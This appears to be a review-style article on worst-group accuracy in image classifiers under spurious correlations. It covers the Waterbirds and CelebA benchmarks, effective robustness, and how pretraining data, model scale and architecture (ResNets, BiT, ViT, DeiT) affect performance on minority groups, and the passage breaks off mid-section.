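# Effects of pretraining data, model scale and architecture on worst-group accuracy in vision

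## Worst-group accuracy, the two datasets and pretrained backbones

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy a classifier reaches on any of several predefined groups of test images. Researchers report it alongside average accuracy because a classifier can label almost every image correctly and still fail on one small, recognisable kind. This usually happens because the classifier relies on a misleading cue. If most gulls in the training photographs have the sea behind them, a neural network can learn to treat water as evidence for "waterbird" and then mislabel a gull in front of a forest.

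Most image classifiers of this kind start from a backbone, a network already trained on a large general collection of images. The backbone turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and a final layer computes the label from them. Since about 2020, researchers have tested whether a better backbone reduces failures on rare groups, and whether the reduction is larger than expected from its higher average accuracy.

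### Groups and accuracies

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) defined the groups that most later work uses. Each image has a label, such as waterbird or landbird, and an attribute, such as a water or land background. The attribute is spurious if it is correlated with the label in the training data but does not determine it. A core feature, such as the bird's shape, is one that determines the label. A group is all the images with the same label and the same value of the spurious attribute, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, such as waterbirds on land.

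For a classifier $f$ and a group $g$ with $n_g$ test images, the accuracy on the group and the worst-group accuracy (WGA) are

$$\mathrm{Acc}_g(f)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\mathbb{1}[f(x_i)=y_i],\qquad \mathrm{WGA}(f)=\min_{g}\,\mathrm{Acc}_g(f),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the predicted label $f(x_i)$ matches the true label $y_i$, and 0 otherwise. Average accuracy is usually a weighted sum,

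$$\mathrm{Acc}(f)=\sum_g p_g\,\mathrm{Acc}_g(f),$$

in which $p_g$ is the group's share of the training images. With these weights the average estimates how well the classifier would do on new images drawn in the same proportions as the training images. The worst-group gap is $\mathrm{Acc}(f)-\mathrm{WGA}(f)$. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, explain how to read it: a classifier that relies on the spurious attribute typically has a poor WGA, while one that relies on core features has more uniform accuracies across the groups.

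Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over the training images and uses no group labels. A group that supplies 1% of the images has a weight of 1% in that average, so errors on it add little to the loss. This only partly explains the accuracy gap, because a large network can fit every training image, including the rare ones. In that case, Sagawa and colleagues attribute the gap to poor generalization, since the network classifies the rare training images correctly but does much worse on new images from the same group.

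Besides WGA, *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of research on spurious correlations, lists the plain mean of the group accuracies and the accuracy on "bias-conflicting" groups, typically the minority groups of the training set. WGA is harsher than either because it depends only on the worst group, which can differ between classifiers.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Most of the evidence on backbones comes from two datasets, though *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) also uses UrbanCars, a set of car images.

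Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, using the supplied masks that mark each bird's pixels, and pasting the birds onto scenes from the Places dataset. The water backgrounds are oceans or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo or broadleaf forests. Seabirds such as gulls and puffins count as waterbirds, as do waterfowl such as mallards, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have a water background and 95% of landbirds have a land background.

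In the validation and test sets, unlike the training set, half of each class appears on each background, which provides enough images to estimate accuracy on the rare groups. This balance makes the benchmark somewhat less realistic. Researchers use the validation set to choose training settings, and as Sagawa and colleagues point out, tuning for WGA might be harder and noisier if that set were as skewed as the training set.

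CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. The task is to classify whether the person is blond, and gender is the spurious attribute. Its images are not composites, so extra pictures of blond men could not be made to balance the groups, and the dataset keeps its original split and skew in the training, validation and test sets. The training counts below come from Izmailov and colleagues. The Waterbirds test counts come from *ExMap* (2024), a paper on improving group robustness without group labels, and the CelebA test counts come from *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024).

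| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| CelebA | non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| CelebA | non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
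| CelebA | blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
| CelebA | blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |

The counts add up to 4,795 training images for Waterbirds and 162,770 for CelebA. Background is a stronger cue in Waterbirds than gender is in CelebA. A classifier that used only the background would have a weighted average accuracy of 95% on Waterbirds and a WGA of zero. In the CelebA training set, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, so "not blond" is the better guess for both. A classifier that used only gender would therefore label everyone non-blond, which gives an average accuracy of 85% and again a WGA of zero. Waterbirds also has a small group in each class, whereas in CelebA the non-blond class is almost evenly split between women and men, and the only rare group is blond men.

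The weighted average can barely change when WGA falls sharply. Suppose a classifier gets 99% of landbirds on land right, 95% of waterbirds on water, 92% of landbirds on water and 90% of waterbirds on land. Its weighted average on Waterbirds is 97.7% and its WGA is 90%. If accuracy on waterbirds on land, the group with 56 training images, falls from 90% to 45%, WGA halves, but the weighted average drops by only $45 \times 56/4{,}795 \approx 0.53$ points, to 97.2%. Many readers of a results table would attribute that change to chance. The Waterbirds test set has 642 waterbirds on land among 5,794 images, so an unweighted test average would fall by about 5.0 points, more than nine times as much.

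Most studies use the weighted average, but *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports the unweighted one because the groups in its training and test sets differ. After the fall in the example, the same predictions give a worst-group gap of 52 points with the weighted average and 45 with the unweighted one, so gaps from papers with different conventions are not comparable. WGA does not depend on the weights.

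Worst-group accuracy is often measured on small samples. If blond men are the worst group on CelebA, the score is based on 180 images, and at 90% accuracy its standard error is about 2.2 points. For the 642 waterbirds on land, the standard error at the same accuracy is about 1.2 points. Testing two backbones on the same images removes some of this noise from the comparison, but a two-point lead on CelebA is still weak evidence. Some Waterbirds labels are also wrong. LaBonte and colleagues mention this but use the uncorrected version, as is standard.

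### What the experiments vary

Pretraining data comes in four main kinds. ImageNet-1k, the most common, has labeled images from about 1,000 classes. ImageNet-21k, which some papers call ImageNet-22k, has about 21,000 classes and many more images. The third kind is image-text pairs, which are pictures with their captions. The best-known models trained on them are CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) models. CLIP trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture's features are similar to those of its own caption but not to those of other pictures' captions. The fourth kind is unlabeled images. SimCLR and Barlow Twins train a network to give matching features to two altered copies of an image, and masked autoencoders (MAE) learn to fill in hidden parts of an image.

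Size can mean depth (the number of layers), width (the number of channels in a layer) or the number of parameters, which are the values adjusted in training. These do not always increase together. In LaBonte and colleagues' list of ResNets, the standard family of convolutional networks, ResNet-101 is deeper than ResNet-50 but equally wide, and has 42.5 million parameters compared with 23.5 million. ResNet-50's stage outputs are four times as wide as ResNet-34's, but it has only about 2 million more parameters. The three smallest ConvNeXt-V2 models differ only in width. "Larger" is therefore ambiguous in this literature, and a trend along one family mixes at least two kinds of change.

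Three architectures recur. A ResNet is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image, layer after layer. It also adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, which makes deep networks trainable. ConvNeXt is also convolutional but uses many design details from transformers. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and uses attention, which lets the features of each patch draw on those of every other patch. In a name like ViT-B/16, the letter gives the model's size (B for Base) and the number is the side of a patch in pixels.

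Researchers usually download pretrained backbones, in which architecture and pretraining are often tied together. Izmailov and colleagues' collection includes ResNets pretrained on ImageNet-1k with labels, while its ConvNeXt and ViT models come in versions pretrained on ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k. A ResNet pretrained on ImageNet-1k and a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k differ in both architecture and pretraining data, so separating the two effects requires comparing models that differ in only one.

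There are also different ways to apply a backbone to Waterbirds or CelebA.

- Fine-tuning continues the training of the whole network, with a new final layer, on the target dataset. The features themselves can change, so the result reflects the target data as well as the pretraining.
- A linear probe keeps the backbone frozen and trains only a linear classifier on its features. The probe cannot add information that the features lack, but a skewed target dataset can still lead it to put weight on the background.
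- Zero-shot classification needs no training on the target dataset: the user writes a text prompt for each label, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and each image gets the label of the prompt it matches best. The skew of the Waterbirds training set cannot affect the result, though correlations in the pretraining data can.

A worst-group accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows how the model was trained, especially because some studies fine-tune a backbone and then retrain its last layer on group-balanced images.

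### Effective robustness

If a larger backbone has both higher WGA and higher average accuracy than a smaller one, some of the WGA gain may be what any better classifier would show. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to subtract that part. They compared the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers on the standard test set with their accuracy on test sets that other researchers had collected separately. The same method can be applied to groups by replacing standard accuracy with average accuracy, and accuracy on the new test set with WGA.

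The procedure begins with a set of baseline models, each of which becomes a point on a plot of WGA against average accuracy. Both axes use the logit scale, $\mathrm{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which stretches the region near 100%, where one more point is harder to gain. A straight line through the points predicts WGA from average accuracy. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write out such a line. In terms of average accuracy $x$ it is

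$$\beta(x)=\mathrm{expit}\big(w\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+b\big),$$

where expit is the inverse of logit and the fit determines $w$ and $b$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its residual, the vertical distance from the line:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{WGA}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{Acc}(f)\big).$$

A gain "beyond what average accuracy predicts" is a positive $\rho$. For example, a hypothetical line with $w=1$ and $b=-2$ predicts a WGA of 72.0% for a model with 95% average accuracy and 81.4% for one with 97%. Suppose a small backbone has 95% average accuracy and 72% WGA, and a large one has 97% and 83%. The large one leads by 11 points on the worst group, but the line predicts 9.4 of those points from its higher average accuracy, so its effective robustness is only 1.6 points.

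A positive residual is not enough to recommend a backbone, because a change can raise $\rho$ while lowering both accuracies. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is accuracy on the harder test set with the change minus accuracy without it. They want both measures to be positive.

The residual also depends on which models the line is fitted to. Taori and colleagues used 78 networks trained on ImageNet without any robustness technique. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) likewise fits its ImageNet line to standard neural networks only, and *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) uses models trained from scratch, with a probit scale instead of a logit scale. The residual measures what pretraining adds if the line is fitted to models trained from scratch, but how one backbone differs from the others if it is fitted to pretrained backbones.

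Models are harder to compare when their training data differ, because their robustness ranking can depend on which test set is used for the horizontal axis. Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of image-text pairs. The YFCC models looked more robust when plotted against ImageNet accuracy, lying mostly above the line of the ImageNet models, but the ranking mostly reversed when the horizontal axis showed accuracy on a YFCC test set. They propose predicting from both accuracies at once. The same problem arises on Waterbirds when a plot mixes fine-tuned backbones with zero-shot CLIP, because the weighted average reflects the training distribution of the fine-tuned models but not that of CLIP.

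The relation may also not be a straight line. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of several datasets, including Waterbirds, and plotted accuracy on the minority images against accuracy on the majority images. The points followed a curve that bent more as the spurious correlation in the training data grew stronger, and in some parts of the curve higher majority accuracy went with lower minority accuracy. The two majority groups make up 95% of the weighted average on Waterbirds, so a plot of WGA against average accuracy may well bend in the same way. A straight line fitted to an upward-bending curve is too low at both ends. The logit scale may remove some of the bend, but if any remains, the most accurate backbones will have a positive residual even if they differ from the others only in average accuracy.

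## Larger ResNets with and without pretraining

Two early studies of network size appear to reach opposite conclusions. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan et al., 2020) found that WGA on Waterbirds and CelebA fell as models grew. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan et al., 2021) found that WGA rose or stayed level on the same two datasets. Much of the disagreement comes from the training objective, which at least one later paper misreports. Both studies report worst-group error, which is 100% minus WGA.

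### What grew in the 2020 experiments

A model is overparameterized if it has more parameters than it needs to fit every training example. Adding parameters beyond that point usually improves average accuracy, and Sagawa and colleagues asked whether it also improves worst-group accuracy.

The researchers trained a ResNet-10, a ten-layer network, on CelebA at widths from 1 to 96. The paper doesn't mention pretrained weights, so the networks presumably started from random ones. They trained for 50 epochs, or passes through the training set. Worst-group error was unstable between epochs, so the researchers averaged it over the last ten.

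For Waterbirds, the researchers instead used a frozen ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet, to turn each image into a feature vector $x$. They multiplied $x$ by a random matrix $W$ with $m$ rows, set negative results to zero, and trained a logistic regression (a linear classifier) on the resulting $m$ numbers. They varied $m$ from 1 to 10,000 but kept the backbone the same size. Extra random features give the classifier more ways to fit individual training images, but they add no information about the bird beyond what the ResNet-18 already extracted.

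For the main results, both models minimized a reweighted loss,

$$\hat{\mathcal{R}}_{\text{reweight}}(w)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\frac{1}{\hat{p}_g}\,\ell\big(w;(x,y)\big)\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one image and $\hat{p}_g$ is the share of the training set that belongs to the image's group. Dividing by the share makes every group count equally. On Waterbirds, one waterbird on land then weighs as much as 62 landbirds on land. This objective needs a group label for every training image.

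Later papers describe the 2020 result differently. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) and Pham and colleagues describe it as a result about reweighting minority groups, while LaBonte and colleagues describe ResNet-18 networks of increasing width trained with class-imbalanced ERM. The reweighting description is correct, because the 2020 paper's main curves all use the reweighted loss and plain ERM appears only in an appendix. LaBonte and colleagues' description of the architecture is also inaccurate, because the CelebA network was a ResNet-10 and the ResNet-18 used for Waterbirds had a fixed size.

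| Dataset | Objective | Model | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | reweighted | width 1 | 74.4% |
| CelebA | reweighted | wide, no training errors | below 40% |
| CelebA | ERM | any width | below 50% |
| Waterbirds | reweighted | 90 random features | 73.4% |
| Waterbirds | reweighted | no training errors, best case | 57.6% |
| Waterbirds | ERM | any number of features | about 56% |

Average accuracy improved with size under both objectives. The best ERM averages were 95.4% on CelebA (at width 96) and 95.8% on Waterbirds (at 6,000 random features).

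With reweighting, the best model on each dataset was too small to fit its training set. The width-1 network misclassified 12.4% of its worst training group, and the model with 90 random features misclassified 17.7%. The wide CelebA networks classified all the training images of blond men correctly but misclassified most new images of blond men. Under ERM, the small models were already poor on the worst group, so larger ones could not do much worse.

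### Why a large model can use the background and memorize the exceptions

Sagawa and colleagues explain the drop with a linear model. Each example has a label $y=\pm1$ and a spurious attribute $a=\pm1$. In the majority groups $a=y$, and in the minority groups $a=-y$. The input has three parts:

$$x_{\text{core}}\sim\mathcal{N}(y,\sigma_{\text{core}}^2),\qquad x_{\text{spu}}\sim\mathcal{N}(a,\sigma_{\text{spu}}^2),\qquad x_{\text{noise}}\sim\mathcal{N}\Big(0,\tfrac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{N}I_N\Big).$$

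In Waterbirds, $x_{\text{core}}$ corresponds to the bird, $x_{\text{spu}}$ to the background, and $x_{\text{noise}}$ to incidental details of a single photograph. The model predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$, and its size is $N$, the number of noise features.

With $N=0$, the small model has only two weights, one for the bird (the core feature) and one for the background, so it cannot make an exception for a single image. If it relied on the background, it would get the minority examples wrong, and reweighting gives those examples half of the total weight. The model therefore does better with the core feature, even if that feature is noisier. With $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2=1$, the core feature alone has the wrong sign for about 16% of the examples in each group.

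When $N$ is much larger than the number of training examples $n$, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular, and each has a squared length of about $\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$. Here, memorizing example $i$ means adding $\alpha_i x_{\text{noise}}^{(i)}$ to the weights, which changes the model's output on that example by about $\alpha_i\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ and barely changes its output on any other. This adds about $\alpha_i^2\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ to the squared length of the weight vector.

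Since the large model can memorize anything, many weight vectors classify the whole training set correctly. Logistic regression with vanishing regularization ends up at one of them, the maximum-margin classifier, which points in the same direction as the solution of

$$\min_w \|w\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y^{(i)}\big(w\cdot x^{(i)}\big)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i.$$

The group weights $1/\hat{p}_g$ no longer appear. Each example imposes the same constraint regardless of its group's weight, so reweighting and ERM give the same classifier in this limit. Whether that classifier relies on the bird or the background depends on the norm of $w$, most of which comes from memorization.

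The two costs are easy to compare if the spurious feature has no noise and the noise vectors are exactly perpendicular.

- A classifier that uses the background can set $w_{\text{spu}}=1$. Every majority example then meets its constraint. Each minority example has an output of 1 in the wrong direction and needs 1 in the right direction, so memorization must supply a change of 2, at a cost of $4/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$. The total is about $4n_{\min}/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples.
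- A classifier that uses the bird must memorize every example whose core feature is too weak or points the wrong way, and those occur in all groups. With $\sigma_{\text{core}}^2=1$, even the best value of $w_{\text{core}}$ leaves an average cost of about $0.46/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ per example, or $0.46n/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ in total.

Suppose 100 of 200,100 examples belong to the minority. Using the background adds about $400/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ to the squared norm of the weight vector, while using the bird adds about $92{,}000/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$. The shortest weight vector therefore relies on the background and memorizes the 100 exceptions. A new minority example has a noise vector almost perpendicular to all the memorized ones, so the memorized corrections don't apply and the model predicts its label from the background.

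The paper proves the same scaling, $n_{\min}$ for the background and $n$ for the bird, but with different constants. It then extends the argument to classifiers that mix the two features. Under the resulting theorem, a sufficiently large model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, while the reweighted model with $N=0$ has an error below one quarter when the training set is very large. The large-model result assumes that at most one example in 2,001 is a minority example. In Waterbirds, one in 20 is, so the theorem does not cover the benchmark.

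Sagawa and colleagues simulated less extreme group proportions, training reweighted random-feature models like those for Waterbirds on 3,000 examples, 10% of them in the minority. The best WGA, 71.5%, came from a small model, while large ones levelled off at about 45%. When the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise centred on zero, or made the groups equal in size, a large model had the best WGA. Small models had higher WGA than large ones only if the spurious feature was at least as informative as the core feature.

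The same reasoning suggests fixing this by discarding majority-group images until all groups are the same size. The background is then wrong as often as it is right, so relying on it doesn't reduce how much the model has to memorize. For CelebA, this leaves 3.4% of the training set. An overparameterized ResNet-10 trained on this subset reached a WGA of 84.9% and an average accuracy of 88.9%, compared with 74.4% and 88.7% for the width-1 network trained on all the data with reweighting. Larger models also did better on the worst group when trained this way. I think this is the most useful result in the paper for anyone choosing a backbone, because it rules out size alone as the cause of the drop.

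Some of the explanation rests on assumptions that may not hold for photographs. The researchers acknowledge that their toy model assumes the background is the less noisy feature, whereas a real network may rely on the background because it is simpler to compute. The result that the group weights disappear is also specific to logistic regression trained to its limit. *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime* (2024) bounds the error on each group for overparameterized linear models with a spurious feature. In those models, a larger weight on the minority does improve robustness, but it lowers average accuracy.

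### Depth and width under ordinary training

Pham and colleagues studied training without group labels, so they used ERM throughout. To vary depth, they used ResNet-18, -34, -101 and -152 and four networks from VGG, an older convolutional family. To vary width, they used ResNet-18 at its standard width and three narrower ones, and MobileNetV2, a compact network, at several widths. They trained the ResNets from both pretrained and random weights, but VGG and MobileNetV2 only from pretrained weights. The tasks included predicting hair colour on CelebA and, on the same photographs, predicting lipstick with earrings as the spurious attribute.

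The researchers trained all networks until they fit almost every training image, usually for 100 epochs, and reported errors averaged over the last ten. They also reshuffled the images between the training, validation and test sets, keeping the group proportions, and repeated the training to obtain confidence intervals. Within each series, they used the same learning rate and other settings for every network size. This simplifies the comparison, but settings that suit one depth may suit another less well.

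| Starting weights | Waterbirds | CelebA, hair colour | CelebA, lipstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | WGA rises with size | no clear change | no clear change |
| Random | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |

The paper gives only one figure for the improvement, reporting that a pretrained ResNet-152 had a worst-group error on Waterbirds "approximately 18.39%" lower than a pretrained ResNet-18. It does not specify whether this means percentage points or a relative reduction, and the text gives neither of the two errors. Elsewhere the paper lists an ERM worst-group accuracy of 39.47% on Waterbirds, without naming the network. If that network were the ResNet-18, an 18.39-point drop in error would raise worst-group accuracy to about 58%, while a relative drop of 18.39% would raise it to about 51%.

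Both figures are well below the 84.6% that Pham and colleagues quote for group DRO, a method that uses group labels to minimize the loss on the worst group. They therefore recommend larger pretrained models only when group labels are unavailable. They plot average error next to worst-group error but do not predict one from the other, so it is unclear from their results whether the Waterbirds gain is larger than the improvement in average error would predict.

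The flat CelebA curves are weaker evidence than they look, because a benefit of two or three points could easily go unnoticed. The paper's ERM accuracy for hair colour is 58.41%, and at that level a single measurement on 180 blond men has a standard error of about 3.7 points. *the effects of scale on worst-group performance* (2022), a set of informal research notes, reports a similar pattern for pretrained ResNets trained with ERM. Averaged over 11 random seeds, the gap between groups on CelebA did not consistently shrink as models grew, and on Waterbirds there was "a bit of a relationship". The notes' author suspected that the CelebA training settings were poorly tuned. LaBonte and colleagues later found that scaling pretrained models helps only with suitable class balancing.

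### Training from scratch on Waterbirds

Pretraining made a larger difference than size. In Pham and colleagues' experiments, pretrained networks did much better on the worst group than randomly initialized networks of the same architecture. Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023) give exact figures for Waterbirds in *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, but for a ViT-Base rather than a ResNet. They trained it with ERM for up to 200 epochs, with early stopping on validation performance, and averaged the results over five seeds. They kept the model with either the best average accuracy or the best WGA on the validation set. Selecting by WGA requires group labels for that set.

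| Starting weights | Model chosen by | Average accuracy | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | average accuracy | 65.1% | 4.5% |
| Random | WGA | 53.3% | 10.1% |
| Pretrained | average accuracy | 95.5% | 80.1% |
| Pretrained | WGA | 94.1% | 85.4% |

The gain in WGA is about 75 points under both selection rules. Not all of it comes from less reliance on the background, because the network trained from scratch had barely learned the task. A classifier that labels every bird a landbird gets 77% of the training images and 78% of the test images right, well above the network's 65.1%. Waterbirds has only 4,795 training images, which is very few for training a vision transformer from scratch. The comparison therefore mixes two effects of pretraining, a general ability to recognise birds and a smaller dependence on the background. The average accuracies suggest that the first accounts for a good part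 of the gain.

### How far the two studies agree

The training objective explains most of the apparent conflict. Under ERM, the 2020 paper also found that increasing model size did no harm. Pham and colleagues reran its set-up with ResNet-10 networks of different widths on CelebA and random features on Waterbirds. As size increased, worst-group error fell slightly or levelled off, at around 50% for both CelebA hair colour and Waterbirds. The 2020 paper's appendix reports errors above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds. Both studies therefore found that ERM models in this set-up do badly on the worst group at every size.

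The 2020 paper adds that reweighting helps small models but stops working for large ones. The toy model explains both results. ERM does little to make a small model use the core feature, since minority examples contribute almost nothing to the loss, and relying on the background can even lower the average loss. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* proves a trade-off of this kind for linear regression. Reweighting changes this trade-off for a small model, but a large one can achieve a low reweighted loss by memorizing examples.

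Pham and colleagues found that larger ResNets had better worst-group accuracy only when the networks were pretrained, so initialization helps explain the improvement. It cannot explain why the other study found that larger models did worse, because Pham and colleagues' randomly initialized ResNets did not get worse with size either. A pretrained ResNet-152 can memorize more than a pretrained ResNet-18, but it also starts with different and probably better features. In the random-feature experiment on Waterbirds, increasing model size added only the capacity to memorize.

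The toy model suggests why better features could matter even to a network that fits every training image. With 5% of examples in the minority, as on Waterbirds, fitting the training set using the background takes a squared weight norm of about $0.20n/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$. Using the bird takes $0.46n/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ if the core feature has a standard deviation of 1, but only about $0.07n/\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2$ if the standard deviation is 0.5. A backbone that represents birds more cleanly could therefore make the required norm smaller for the bird than for the background. This is a conjecture about real networks, since neither study measured how noisy its backbones' features were.

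The studies differ less in when they stopped training than one might expect. Both trained their networks for a fixed number of epochs and averaged the last ten, and the logistic regressions ran until they converged. Memorization dominates when a model fits every training image, so both sets of results describe a harsher case than training with early stopping. When Sagawa and colleagues regularized strongly enough to prevent a perfect fit, the worst-group accuracy of large reweighted models improved considerably. A small model was still the best on CelebA, but larger models now did better on Waterbirds within the range tested.

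Longer training can also lower WGA by itself. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ConvNeXt-V2 on CelebA, sampling the blond class more often to balance the two classes, and WGA collapsed as training went on. They attribute this to overfitting on the few blond men, whose photographs were repeated many times. They report that well-tuned early stopping appears to reduce the problem.

Neither study fine-tuned pretrained backbones of increasing size with the group-reweighted loss. The 2020 paper's CelebA experiments enlarged a ResNet-10 that apparently had no pretraining, and its Waterbirds experiments enlarged only the classifier on top of a frozen ResNet-18. Pham and colleagues enlarged pretrained networks but did not reweight. Their results support choosing a larger pretrained ResNet for Waterbirds under ERM, but do not establish that this choice is safe when the training loss uses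 group labels.

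## ImageNet-21k pretraining in transformers and convolutional networks

Pham and colleagues found a large difference in worst-group accuracy between pretrained and randomly initialized networks. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) examined how much the pretraining data matters by comparing ImageNet-1k, which has 1.3 million images, with ImageNet-21k, which has 12.8 million by their count. They tested transformers and convolutional networks, all fine-tuned with ERM.

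### Twelve networks on Waterbirds

The convolutional networks were six Big Transfer (BiT) models, which are ResNets in three sizes. R50x3 has 50 layers and is three times as wide as R50x1, while R101x1 is deeper than R50x1 but not wider. BiT-S models are pretrained on ImageNet-1k and BiT-M models on ImageNet-21k. The transformers were three ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k and three DeiTs (data-efficient image transformers) pretrained on ImageNet-1k. A DeiT has the same architecture as the ViT of the same size, but its pretraining used extensive data augmentation (random changes to the training images).

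| Pretraining set | Network | Parameters | Average accuracy | WGA | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k | ViT-B/16 | 86.1M | 96.8% | 89.3% | 93.9% |
| ImageNet-21k | ViT-S/16 | 21.8M | 96.3% | 85.5% | 93.3% |
| ImageNet-21k | ViT-Ti/16 | 5.6M | 89.5% | 71.7% | 77.6% |
| ImageNet-21k | BiT-M-R50x3 | 211M | 94.9% | 80.5% | 92.9% |
| ImageNet-21k | BiT-M-R101x1 | 42.5M | 94.1% | 77.5% | 92.2% |
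| ImageNet-21k | BiT-M-R50x1 | 23.5M | 92.1% | 75.1% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-1k | DeiT-B/16 | 86.1M | 85.9% | 44.6% | 71.9% |
| ImageNet-1k | DeiT-S/16 | 21.8M | 84.5% | 46.7% | 74.3% |
| ImageNet-1k | DeiT-Ti/16 | 5.6M | 83.4% | 41.8% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-1k | BiT-S-R50x3 | 211M | 87.0% | 60.3% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet-1k | BiT-S-R101x1 | 42.5M | 87.3% | 64.9% | 80.8% |
| ImageNet-1k | BiT-S-R50x1 | 23.5M | 86.3% | 63.5% | 78.7% |

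The consistency column comes from a test with swapped backgrounds, described below. The averages appear to be unweighted averages over the test set. If they were weighted by each group's share of the training set, DeiT-B's average of 85.9% would mean that it got at most 88% of the majority-group images right, which is implausibly low for such a network.

The BiT rows give the cleaner comparison of pretraining sets, because the two models in each pair have the same architecture. ImageNet-21k raised worst-group accuracy by 20.2 points for R50x3, 12.6 for R101x1 and 11.6 for R50x1. The ViTs beat the DeiTs of the same size by 30 to 45 points, but those pairs differ in pretraining recipe as well as data.

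Larger networks had higher worst-group accuracy (WGA) only when pretrained on ImageNet-21k. With that pretraining, WGA rose with model size from 71.7% to 89.3% among the ViTs and from 75.1% to 80.5% among the BiT-M models. Among the BiT-S models, the largest scored 60.3% and the smallest 63.5%, and DeiT-B scored slightly lower than DeiT-S. A network with nine times as many parameters therefore showed no measurable gain, but the drops are too small to show that size does harm, since a WGA of 60% on 642 images has a standard error of 1.9 points.

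The smallest ViT, ViT-Ti, classified only 81.6% of its worst training group correctly, whereas the other five ImageNet-21k networks classified every training image correctly. Part of the difference between ViT-Ti and ViT-S therefore arises because ViT-Ti was too small for the task.

### Architecture at equal average accuracy

DeiT-B and BiT-S-R50x1 were both pretrained on ImageNet-1k and have similar average accuracies, 85.9% and 86.3%, but their worst-group accuracies are 44.6% and 63.5%. A linear fit on average accuracy would predict almost the same worst-group accuracy for both networks, so average accuracy cannot explain the 18.9-point difference.

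DeiT-B and the BiT have nearly equal average accuracy, but their accuracy differs within groups. Waterbirds on land make up 11% of the test images. If they are the worst group for both networks, DeiT-B's lower accuracy on them reduces its average by 2.1 points relative to the BiT, and it must recover 1.7 of those points through higher accuracy on the other three groups combined.

The effective-robustness line, a least-squares fit to the six BiT networks on the logit scale, has a slope of 0.85 and an intercept of −1.07. It predicts WGA from average accuracy, giving 86% for ViT-B, 85% for ViT-S and 68% for ViT-Ti, and the three networks exceed these predictions by only 1 to 4 points. The DeiTs fall 13 to 17 points below their predicted values. Average accuracy therefore predicts most of the ViTs' lead over the BiT-M models, but not the DeiTs' deficit.

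This line is rough. The six BiT networks form two clusters, one for each pretraining set, and a line can pass close to any two clusters. ViT-B and ViT-S also lie beyond the line's upper end.

The matched pair also doesn't isolate architecture completely. Size is unlikely to explain the gap. Although DeiT-B has almost four times as many parameters as BiT-S-R50x1, DeiT-S is close to the BiT in size and still scores 16.8 points lower on the worst group. The pretraining recipe is a more serious problem, because only the DeiTs had extensive augmentation.

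Fine-tuning length also differed. The researchers used batches of 512 images and trained the BiT models for 500 steps, the small and tiny transformers for 1,000 and the base transformers for 2,000. On the 4,795 Waterbirds images, that makes about 53, 107 and 214 epochs. In a separate test on ViT-S, average test accuracy stopped rising after 30 epochs, but accuracy on minority images kept improving until about epoch 50. BiT training thus ended roughly where ViT-S's minority-image accuracy levelled off, and a BiT may need longer. The released code, *vit spurious robustness*, adds to the uncertainty because its notes recommend 2,000 steps for ViT-B, but its sample command uses 700.

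### Background swaps and bird-free scenes

WGA can be low because a network follows the background or because it recognises some birds poorly. To separate the two, Ghosal and colleagues cut out each bird and pasted it onto a water scene and a land scene. For each pair of images $x_i$ and $\bar{x}_i$, with the same bird and opposite backgrounds, they checked whether the prediction stayed the same:

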